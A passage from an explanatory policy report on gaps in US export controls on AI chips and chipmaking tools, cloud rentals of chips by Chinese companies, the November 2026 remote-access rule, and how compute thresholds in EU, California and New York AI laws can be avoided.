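| Majority ownership | Whether companies on the list own at least half of the buyer | Companies in which they own 49%, or which they control without owning the shares |
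| Headquarters or ultimate parent | Whether the buyer, or the company at the top of its ownership chain, has its headquarters in a restricted country | Companies whose top owner is elsewhere; an independent firm that secretly buys for someone else |

A seller can search a list of names in minutes, but tracing shareholders takes longer, and in some countries the records are not public. The headquarters test is the broadest, since it also covers companies that no government has accused of wrongdoing.

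### Names on the Entity List

Until September 2025 the Entity List used the first test. Listing a company also restricted its branches in the same country, even those trading under another name, but not its "legally distinct" subsidiaries. In the rule that ended this approach (Federal Register, 2025), BIS explained that listed companies could set up new firms abroad to receive the goods, and that it then had to publish another rule naming each one, after which the company could set up more.

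Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, traced one such subsidiary through Chinese procurement records. In March 2023 BIS listed Inspur Group, a technology conglomerate, for acquiring American goods in support of China's military modernisation. Its subsidiary Haucore still received chipmaking tools from California, Germany and Britain as late as the summer of 2024. In 2021 Haucore had supplied a laser diode to an institute of the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons.

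Kharon's records do not show that any of the tools went on to Inspur or the academy. If Haucore bought them for its own use, the old test did not bar the sale. But BIS has long warned that a subsidiary acting as "an agent, a front, or a shell company" for a listed parent would probably break the export rules. Whether the purchase was avoidance or evasion depends on who Haucore was acting for, and the seller sees the same buyer and the same order either way.

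### The Affiliates Rule

On 29 September 2025 BIS adopted the second test. Under its Affiliates Rule, a foreign company in which listed companies owned 50% or more was subject to the Entity List restrictions even if BIS had not named it. BIS took the threshold from the US Treasury's long-standing practice in financial sanctions, partly because many exporters already had systems for checking it. The rule also applied to companies owned by parties on a separate list of military buyers or by some parties under Treasury sanctions.

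The rule adds up the stakes of different listed owners. In BIS's example, Company A owns 35% of Company C and Company B owns 15%. A and B are both on the Entity List, so listed companies own half of C and the restrictions apply to it. A's licensing terms are stricter than B's, so C is subject to A's terms, and would be even if the two stakes were swapped.

The restriction then passes down the ownership chain. Company C owns 50% of Company D. Because C is now restricted, its whole stake in D counts, and D is restricted too. The rule does not multiply the percentages, which would give A and B together only a 25% interest in D. Kharon says in a guide to the rule that the calculation "resets" at each level.

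Small changes to the same example give very different results:

| Owners of Company C | Share that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A 35%, B 15%, unconnected investors 50% | 50% | C is restricted, and so is D |
| A 35%, B 14%, unconnected investors 51% | 49% | No automatic restriction on C or D |
| A 49%, an unconnected fund 51% | 49% | No automatic restriction on C or D |
| A 49%, a fund 51%, and A owns half of the fund | 100% | C is restricted, and so is D |

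In the second row, B has sold one percentage point of its stake in C. C is therefore no longer restricted, and neither is D, because C's holding in D no longer counts. In the last row, A has tried to avoid the restriction by investing through a fund, but A owns half of the fund, so the fund is also restricted and its 51% is added to A's own 49%.

A 49% holding still has consequences. BIS treats a significant minority stake or shared directors as a "red flag" that the goods might be diverted to the listed owner, and the exporter has to investigate further before shipping. An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of the buyer, but not how much, must find out, obtain a licence or find an exception that applies. BIS can also add the 49% company to the list by name. But none of this is automatic, and much depends on how thoroughly the exporter investigates.

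The test also measures ownership rather than control. It would have caught the British "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s, whose parent kept exactly half of the shares, but it would not automatically restrict a company whose listed parent held 49% and had the right to choose most of the directors. If BIS lists a subsidiary but not its parent, the parent and its other subsidiaries can still buy.

Under the rule, the published list of names was no longer complete, and exporters could be liable for a sale even if they had made an honest mistake about ownership. BIS expected the Entity List change to produce only about 170 more licence applications a year. That is few for such a broad rule, perhaps because many sellers would drop a customer rather than apply for a licence that BIS would probably refuse.

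### Suspended in exchange for rare earths

The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks, and during that time a temporary licence allowed many of the newly restricted sales to US-allied countries and to joint ventures led by American or allied companies. There is therefore little evidence of how well the 50% test works for export controls.

On 9 October, ten days after the rule took effect, China announced broad new controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and chipmaking. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required a Chinese permit to export certain magnets and other materials, even from one foreign country to another, if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. The ministry would in principle refuse permits for buyers on China's control lists and, under its own affiliate test, for subsidiaries in which those buyers held 50% or more of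 the shares.

The notice does not mention the Affiliates Rule, but on 30 October the United States announced that it would pause the rule for a year. In return, China agreed to suspend the new rare-earth controls, according to Egan, Fisch and colleagues in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*. The US suspension covered the affiliates of every listed company, so subsidiaries of listed companies outside China benefited too.

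BIS's suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) set the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026. Days before that date, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that Beijing had extended its own suspension to the same day. As of December 2026, therefore, a subsidiary of a listed company can still buy what its parent cannot, as long as it is legally distinct, is not itself listed and is not acting for the parent.

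The delay also gives companies time to prepare. Egan and colleagues advised exporters to use it to find out who owns their customers. A listed company could use the same months to sell its stake in a subsidiary down to 49%.

### The dispute over AI chips

The suspension does not affect the separate rule on AI chips, which uses the headquarters test. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, in another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The rule applies wherever the subsidiary is located, so an exporter needs a licence to send these chips to Alibaba's business in Malaysia, just as it does to send them to Alibaba in China.

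In late May 2026, officials in Washington began to argue about whether this requirement had been in force for the previous year. The doubt arose from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to export the most powerful chips to almost anywhere in the world. Because it also covered Chinese subsidiaries, BIS moved those chips from the 2023 paragraph to the new worldwide requirement. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it later.

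No replacement followed. If a company wanted to sell Nvidia servers to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia, the 2023 paragraph no longer covered the chips, and the paragraph that did cover them was part of a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce. Hawkins reports in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that people generally understood the older controls on 45 countries to be still in force, but that BIS had not said whether those controls applied to Chinese companies operating in other countries.

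An anonymous memo dated 29 May 2026, "The floodgates have quietly opened", set out this reasoning and circulated quickly through the government. Two days later, BIS responded in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters did need a licence for these sales. BIS reasoned that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never covered it.

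BIS has some good arguments. The law firm Baker McKenzie read the May 2025 announcement as effectively a return to the 2023 requirement. Lawyers consulted for *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) saw the guidance as a clarification rather than a new restriction. Some exporters had kept applying for licences, including for shipments of Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia.

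A ruling on a different question also helps BIS. On 12 May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the Commerce Department had made a rule when it announced it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and should have submitted that new rule to Congress. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) adds that the Diffusion Rule stays legally in effect until the department finishes rescinding it. If so, the regulations required a licence throughout.

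The opposing argument is that BIS had announced to companies a policy of non-enforcement, which the GAO decision describes as a blanket one. Some Trump officials believed that this policy had made sales to Chinese subsidiaries legal until the Sunday notice. BIS probably has the better case on the text alone. But an exporter that relied on the announcement did not use a gap in the rule's wording and had nothing to hide, so neither avoidance nor evasion describes its conduct well. BIS would look unreasonable if it punished such a company.

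The number of chips that went to Chinese subsidiaries that year is also disputed. Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters quote one industry source who put it in the hundreds of thousands, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, who wrote that Chinese companies had "very likely" been buying at scale. Hawkins found it unclear whether any such sale had taken place. Nvidia maintains that its partners always behaved as if they needed a licence. The Commerce Department had imposed the licence requirement on Nvidia itself by letter, so the doubt mainly concerned the companies that build its chips into servers, which is how most customers buy them. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance covered servers and other products containing the chips.

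The guidance did not recall any chips, and "bona fide" data-centre operators may keep using those they already have until BIS tells them otherwise. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS has not defined "bona fide". BIS also has not settled the older question of whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent, so a joint venture owned half by a Chinese group and half by a Malaysian one may or may not need a licence. The November 2026 rule on remote access made this question less important in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster, shipments of these chips to those countries now need a licence unless the buyer is American or has an American parent.

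### Chip factories next door to each other

Controls on chipmaking equipment have a similar gap, because the Entity List can cover one company, or even one building, but not its neighbour. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, describe two buildings owned by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. BIS had listed one, which worked on advanced chips. The other could import many advanced tools because it was supposed to make only older types of chip. An automated overhead track joined the two, so wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, could pass between them without leaving the clean rooms. If SMIC sent wafers across for processing, the listed building would benefit from tools that it could not import.

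Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, has been on the Entity List for years, but many factories in its network were not on it. One unlisted firm, Pengjin, was building a clean room across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

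Patel and colleagues regard all this as evasion and think it naive to expect neighbouring factories not to share tools and wafers. Their evidence is mostly satellite images, corporate records and spending estimates, which make sharing easy to believe but do not document a particular tool or wafer moving between factories. The purchases were lawful if an unlisted factory kept the tools for its own older chips, but using them for a listed neighbour's advanced chips would break the controls. Patel and colleagues conclude that nobody can check how the equipment is used once it is in China, and that regulators should treat all Chinese chip factories as interchangeable.

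If the Affiliates Rule returns, it will cover unlisted factories that are at least half owned by listed companies, but it will not automatically cover factories that Huawei influences through friendly investors or builds next to.

Sellers have used their own foreign operations in the same way. In October 2024 Lam Research, an American equipment maker, could not ship a certain etching chamber from the United States to an advanced chip factory in China. But it could legally supply the same part from its plant in Malaysia, even to a customer on the Entity List, if no American took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it.

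### The firm that allegedly ordered chips for Huawei

A company with no ownership link to the restricted buyer can also place the order. This is easy in chipmaking because many chip designers have no factories. They send their designs to foundries, which make chips for other companies. The largest is Taiwan's TSMC. A foundry knows who placed the order but may not know who will use the chips.

In an August 2026 letter to BIS, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, alleged that Huawei had used a front company called Sophgo to obtain millions of the main dies for its Ascend AI chips from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 (*Moolenaar*, 2026). In a letter a few weeks earlier, Senator Elizabeth Warren described the same scheme without naming the intermediary and put the number of dies at "potentially millions" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Her letter also cites a Reuters report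 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more.

If the allegation is true, this was evasion, because the order concealed the real customer. Neither of the broader tests would reliably have stopped it. The ownership test would have applied only if listed companies owned at least half of the intermediary, and a headquarters test can be avoided by using an intermediary based in a country without restrictions.

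BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes as aimed at shell companies and intermediary design firms. A foundry must presume that an advanced chip needs an export licence unless it has made certain checks on the customer. But according to Warren's letter, the rule does not itself require a licence. It relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing four months later. After that, a foundry could still presume that a chip was controlled, but it was no longer clear that a controlled chip needed a licence if the customer was in, say, Singapore.

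The May 2026 guidance did not mention foundries. A BIS official told Hawkins that no such loophole existed, and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler testified in July that supplying a Chinese front company would be a violation. That does not help a foundry deceived about who its customer is, so the checks matter. Moolenaar wrote that many companies still treated the licence requirement as in force, but he wanted BIS to put it in writing so that nobody could use the doubt as a defence. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways a foundry can overcome the presumption for chips from designers that BIS has not approved.

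### Anthropic's rule for its own customers

On 4 September 2025, less than four weeks before the Affiliates Rule, Anthropic changed its terms to exclude companies controlled from unsupported countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that such companies had been using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic argued that these companies could be legally forced to share data or help intelligence services, and that they might use Claude's answers to train competing models.

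The new terms combine the ownership and headquarters tests by excluding any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported countries. The Decoder reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected, and that the ban also covered indirect customers. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

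A company that is exactly half Chinese-owned would meet the Affiliates Rule's threshold if its Chinese owners were on the list, but it would not meet Anthropic's. However, Anthropic gives its percentage as an example of control, not as a limit, so it can also refuse a customer with a smaller Chinese stake. This makes a 49% holding less useful as a workaround, but it also leaves customers unable to tell from the published terms whether they qualify. For example, the 50% example does not cover a start-up in Singapore owned personally by two founders from Shanghai, because it counts only shares held by companies. Anthropic would decide whether the broader wording covers it.

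## How does renting computing power get around a ban on selling chips?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips, even through its own subsidiary in Malaysia, could rent them from a Malaysian company with no Chinese owner. In this arrangement, usually called remote access, the customer sends its data and code over a network and downloads the result, which may be a finished model.

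### Why a rental was not an export

American export rules cover goods, software and technical information that leave the United States or move between other countries. A rental moves none of these, because the customer receives only the output of its own computation. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS adopted this view in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, and reaffirmed it in 2014. BIS similarly reasoned that letting a foreigner run a program on an American server was not an export, as long as he could not download it and received no code or licence key.

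A supplier can ship chips to, for example, a telecoms company in Malaysia, which then rents them to a customer in Shanghai. The shipment is an export, so the US government can require a licence for it, but the rental is not. The 2023 headquarters test did not stop the shipment because the test depends on who receives the chips, and the telecoms company is not Chinese.

A chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia never leaves the United States, so there is no shipment for which the government could require an export licence, whoever uses the chip afterwards. In June 2024 The Information reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia chips in the United States from Oracle. In January 2024 the Biden administration had proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs, but it left office without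 finishing the rule.

Both kinds of rental faced some restrictions. BIS warned in May 2025 that a cloud provider could need a licence if it knew a customer in China would use the chips to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial developers.

### The reported deals

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal described one such rental. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought server racks containing about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for about $100 million. The intended customer for the computing power was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. The seller was Aivres, a Californian server maker part-owned by Inspur, the conglomerate that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023. The listing restricts what Inspur may receive, but it does not restrict sales in Indonesia by an American company that Inspur partly owns.

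Tencent's arrangement was much larger. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the company had gained access to about 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese data-centre company. A month earlier, the newspaper had reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres owned by non-Chinese companies. That offshore training had grown since April 2025, when Washington began requiring a licence for the H20.

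The newspapers reported all of these rentals as lawful. The chips went to companies allowed to receive them, and the customers used them in a way that BIS had said for sixteen years its rules did not cover. The rentals were avoidance, and unlike the front company that Huawei allegedly used at TSMC, they did not depend on hiding the customer's name. BIS knew about the gap. When it issued its October 2023 chip rule, it asked the public how to deal with Chinese companies' access to the cloud, and then left the question open.

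The issue came up again in the summer of 2026 with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas.

### Two attempts to close the gap

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted rentals by limiting who could receive chips anywhere in the world. Under BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), buyers in 18 favoured places, including Japan, Taiwan and most of western Europe, could obtain chips more easily than others. In return, according to a legal summary published by JD Supra, some buyers had to certify that they would not transfer the chips' capacity outside those places, and this expressly covered cloud access. A Japanese company that had signed such a certificate could hardly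 have rented those chips to Tencent in China. Indonesia and Malaysia were not among the 18, so sales there would generally have needed a licence. In May 2025, before the rentals to INF Tech and Tencent came to light, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Congress tried a more direct approach with the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export-control statute, to let the Commerce Department control remote access to an item much as it controls the item's export. The House passed an early version in September 2024, but it went no further in the Senate. The House passed the bill again on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22.

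The bill would let the department restrict rentals, but BIS would still have to decide which ones needed a licence. Because the power would apply to the rental, it could in principle cover a data centre in Virginia as well as one in Malaysia, which no control on shipments can do.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted under the existing statute, and its new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, still applies to the chip. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

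The timing was partly due to a scandal. Days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. But the rule was already in preparation. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had reported that a cut-down version of the Diffusion Rule might reach industry as early as September. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that finishing the rule could help the Commerce Department push back against its critics.

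The BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) creates two licence requirements that can apply to the same shipment. One depends on how the chips will be used and the other on where they are going.

The first covers advanced chips, and servers containing them, that a supplier knows will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, counting every chip that serves such companies. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. BIS decides applications case by case, so a Japanese company that wants to rent Blackwell chips to a Chinese company does not face the presumption of refusal that the Chinese company would face if it tried to buy them.

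Several details are there to prevent obvious workarounds:

- **Ultimate parent.** The rule applies the same headquarters test as the 2023 control on chip sales, so Tencent cannot escape it by signing the contract through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also covers "direct or indirect" access, so an intermediary between Tencent and the data centre makes no difference if the supplier knows who the real user is.
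- **Linked data centres.** An operator must add together sites that share resources, balance work and replicate data as one system. Morrison Foerster notes that a digital link between them is enough.
- **Changes of use.** A data centre may order its chips for a Malaysian bank and take on a Chinese AI company two years later. The owner or operator then needs a licence if the new use passes the threshold, even if it was not a party to the original export.
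- **No minimum content.** Foreign products with only a small share of American parts often escape US export rules. Chips covered by this rule do not, even after a manufacturer has built them into a foreign-made server.

Data centres that were already renting this much capacity to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027.

The one deliberate exemption from the licence requirement is for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show each user of a social network or online shop. BIS does not think they pose the same threat to national security.

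The second requirement is the licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of chips being diverted. It applies even if no Chinese customer is involved. American-owned buyers are exempt only if the supplier files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. The exemption covers only this requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to rent Alibaba computing power above the threshold. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

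### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

Dividing the threshold by the total processing performance (TPP) of one chip gives the maximum number of chips that an operator can rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips at or below 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,831 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 574 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 333 |

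The B200 figure is its advertised speed of 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, multiplied by 8. At a TPP of 15,831 each, 758 H200s total 11,999,898, so a 759th would exceed the threshold. BIS considers allowing sales of a chip to buyers in China only if its TPP is under 21,000, and at least 571 of any such chip would fit under the threshold.

Rentals on the scale the newspapers reported would need a licence. If all the chips matched the B200, INF Tech's 2,300 would come to about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 would come to about 45 times.

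The threshold still leaves room for serious work, however, because it limits how fast a customer can compute, not for how long. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. That took its cluster of 2,048 chips a little under two months. A cluster of 758 would need about 3,680 hours (2,788,000 ÷ 758), or roughly five months, if it ran equally efficiently. So a Chinese developer willing to wait could still rent enough computing power at a single site to train a model of V3's size without a licence. V3 dates from 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 take far more computation, so the threshold is a much greater obstacle to a company trying to match them. DeepSeek's figure also leaves out the experiments that came before the final run.

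Newer chips do not loosen this limit, because a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. The allowance is 758 H100s or 333 B200s, which can do about the same amount of arithmetic. But like the 2023 limits on chip sales, this limit ignores memory speed, so a customer who wants to run trained models can still choose chips with faster memory.

### Routes that remain

The simplest route is to stay below the threshold, which the rule plainly permits. A customer that wants more can rent below the threshold at several sites, provided they are not linked. This works for running a finished model, because each site can hold its own copy and answer its own users without communicating with the others. It also works for small experiments and for much of the work of generating answers for a model to learn from. It is less useful for a training run, which slow connections between distant sites would hold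 back, and a network built to join the sites would probably make them "linked".

| Arrangement for a customer in Shanghai | Licence for the data-centre use? |
|---|---|
| 300 B200s at one site in Japan | No: 10.8 million TPP |
| 300 B200s at each of two linked sites in Japan | Yes: 21.6 million TPP together |
| 300 B200s at each of two unlinked sites in Japan | No: each site is below the threshold |
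| 15,000 B200s at one site in Japan | Yes |
| 15,000 B200s at one site in Virginia, with no link to a site abroad | No: nobody exports the chips |

If the sites in the first three rows were in Malaysia, a non-American operator would need a licence under the second requirement to receive the chips at all. BIS could ask about future customers before granting it. Tencent's deal was in Japan, which is not one of the five countries, so a supplier to Japan needs a licence only if it knows about the Chinese customer.

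Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese companies from the rest. For many operators that would be ordinary compliance, because it shows how much capacity Chinese customers use. But the same separation would let an operator split one large rental into three small ones. The rule's definition depends on how the facilities are networked, so it is hard to apply when a customer rents from two unconnected operators and joins the machines with its own software. The operators haven't linked their sites and may not know about each other.

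The exemption for recommender systems has the same weakness as every limit based on use. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all want to train language models, and they also run some of the world's largest recommender systems, which use the same chips. If ByteDance rented 5,000 chips to choose videos and used them at night to train a chatbot, the night-time work would need a licence, but the data centre's owner might see only that the chips were busy. That would be evasion. It is harder to decide what counts as a recommender, because companies increasingly build these systems from the same kind of model that writes text.

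Renting inside the United States may be the largest remaining route. The new rule applies to exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. A Chinese company that loses its capacity in Malaysia could therefore move its work to an American provider willing to accept it. That would bring the work within reach of American courts and investigators, but the company would still be able to use the same chips.

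Last, a customer can deceive an operator about who owns it or who will use the chips. The rule depends on what the supplier knows, and BIS expects suppliers and data centres to investigate whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls the customer, directly or indirectly. These checks should catch a careless subsidiary, but they are less likely to catch an independent company that rents chips in its own name and gives the password to someone in Beijing, which takes much less effort than smuggling a server.

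### Does BIS have the authority?

The rule does not declare that renting a chip is an export, and Wiley concludes that it considerably narrows BIS's old position without entirely overturning it. The rule's legal strength depends on when the chips left the United States and what their owner has done with them since.

BIS's case is strongest for new shipments. It has long refused licences because of how a buyer would use the goods, and restricting whom a data centre serves is similar to restricting what a factory makes. BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of the requirement that already applied to chips for Chinese-owned companies.

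Export controls are harder to apply to chips that are already abroad. If a Malaysian operator replaces a local customer with a Chinese one, the chips stay in the same racks and the operator still owns them. BIS can argue that this is a transfer, because its regulations define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use or end user. That reading is plausible, but it stretches the word "transfer", which most people would use for handing something over.

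Operators that were renting to Chinese companies before 19 November have the best case against BIS, because they have changed nothing since the rule began. Under the rule, they must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS is relying mainly on their need for the next generation of chips. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. An operator accused of breaking the law before November could cite BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014 in its defence.

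The Remote Access Security Act, which only the House has passed, is weak evidence that the 2018 statute doesn't already give BIS the power the bill would grant. Critics can argue that Congress would have little reason to grant a power BIS already had, but a bill can also clarify an existing power. The bill would matter most for rentals inside the United States, where BIS has no shipment to regulate.

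A company that disagrees with BIS has few ways to challenge its decisions. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the department used the 2018 statute to impose the rule without first asking for public comment. The statute also exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary grounds for challenging an agency in court. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force.

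### The case for leaving the cloud open

Supporters of cloud access argue that it gives the United States and its allies more control than selling chips does, because a provider can quickly end a rental but a seller cannot recall a chip that has reached China. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers could keep records of large customers, verify what they are doing and enforce rules against them. On this view, a government worried about Chinese AI should prefer Chinese developers to rent computing power from a friendly company that can monitor their use and cut off access.

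The usual reply is that a developer can copy a trained model before the provider cuts off access. After three months of training, it can transfer the weights to China in a few hours, and cancelling its account afterwards doesn't take the model away. The argument that providers keep control is stronger when the customer is running a model, because the customer needs the chips every day and loses the service as soon as the provider cuts off access.

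The argument also assumes that the provider monitors its customers. Even Microsoft missed the Israeli military's archive of phone calls until journalists reported it. A new Indonesian or Japanese provider with one dominant Chinese customer has less money for monitoring and a stronger reason not to cut that customer off. Before November 2026, American export rules also gave it no general duty to report such a customer. So the supporters are describing what a cloud provider could do if it had to keep records and act on them, and the unregulated rentals of 2025 fell short of that.

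There is also a commercial argument for allowing rentals. Rent from Chinese companies helps to pay for data centres outside China, and it keeps Chinese developers writing software for Nvidia chips. If they lose access, they may put the money into Huawei's chips instead. Nvidia has argued that the export rules were designed to let cloud companies build outside China. The threat of switching is weaker in the short run, because China's factories cannot yet make enough advanced chips to replace what its companies would like to buy or rent, but it grows as those factories expand.

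The two sides differ most over what the chip controls are for. If the aim is to keep American hardware out of the hands of the Chinese army, a chip in Osaka is a much smaller problem than one in Shanghai, and rentals with good records might be acceptable. If the aim is to limit how much computing Chinese companies can use to train advanced models, the chip's location hardly matters. BIS cited the second aim for its November rule, along with the fear that such models would help China's military and intelligence services. Given that aim, it is hard to justify restricting 15,000 chips in Osaka while leaving the same number in Virginia available to the same customer, unless the government is counting on American providers to refuse the business or report it.

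## How do limits on training and releasing models leak?

BIS's November 2026 rule caps how much computing power a Chinese company can rent at one site, but a customer can do more computation by running the same chips for longer. A compute threshold instead applies legal duties or prohibitions to models trained with more than a set total amount of computation. The thresholds in European, Californian and New York law require developers to assess risks, publish safety plans or notify a regulator, but do not forbid large training runs. A developer whose model falls below a threshold can sell it without meeting those duties.

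### What a compute threshold counts

The unit is one operation, a single addition or multiplication. Developers of language models estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

**Operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text**

DeepSeek's V3 was one of the strongest downloadable models in the world when it came out in December 2024, yet its main training run took only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold of 10^25 and a thirtieth of California's 10^26. This estimate uses figures from DeepSeek's technical report, which gives 37 billion weights used per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to process the token and about four more to work out how the weight should change.

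Legislators like training compute as a measure because a developer knows the size of a run before starting it, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. An auditor can also check the figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran. But training compute is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

*s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) shows how rough a measure of capability training compute can be. The researchers fine-tuned a downloadable model with 32 billion weights, meaning that they trained it further, on 1,000 chosen questions with worked answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Even at the chips' theoretical top speed, that is about 2.5 × 10^19 operations, one 400,000th of the EU threshold. The resulting model beat o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released a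 few months earlier, by up to 27% on competition mathematics.

The fine-tuning added a lot of skill for almost no computation. Much of that skill came from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Google had spent far more computation on the Gemini model that wrote the answers, but none of it is included in the smaller model's total. The team then improved the results further while running the model. When it was about to stop reasoning, their software inserted the word "Wait", and the model continued and sometimes corrected its mistake. This extra computation falls outside any training threshold because it happens after training.

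The experiment covered mathematics and science questions, and it started from a model that had already been through a large training run. It does not show that 26 minutes of training can replace such a run, but a developer who already has a good model can improve it a lot without another one. The three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of training on Claude's answers allegedly used the same method, distillation, with 16 million exchanges instead of 1,000 examples.

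A developer could also split a training run between data centres or companies. Splitting it between data centres makes no legal difference if the law counts computation per model, although each site's owner would see only part of the run. Splitting it between companies is more likely to work, because a regulator would then have to decide whose run it was.

### How three laws word it

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 |
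|---|---|---|---|
| Size of run | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26, costing over $100 million |
| Later training | Counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data before release | Counts the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | No separate rule |
| Another company's model | A modifier becomes the provider if it uses more than a third of the original's computation | A developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computation | Covered through the distillation clause |
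| Distillation | The larger model's own training is not on the list of what counts | Not mentioned | Covered if the larger model is a frontier model and the distillation costs over $5 million |
| Company size | No minimum | Heavier duties if revenue, including affiliates', exceeds $500 million | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models |

The EU presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a larger one does not pose it. The threshold therefore mainly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case.

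The one-third test, which comes from guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, has a gap. Suppose Company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and an unconnected Company B adds 2.9 × 10^24. The finished model took 1.19 × 10^25 operations, which is over the EU threshold of 10^25. But A never crossed the threshold, and B used only 32% as much as A, so on the one-third test alone B does not become responsible for the model. The test also gets looser as models grow. A company that modifies a 10^26 model can use up to 3.3 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the EU threshold, before it counts as a provider. The Commission calls the test indicative, so it could depart from it in a blatant case.

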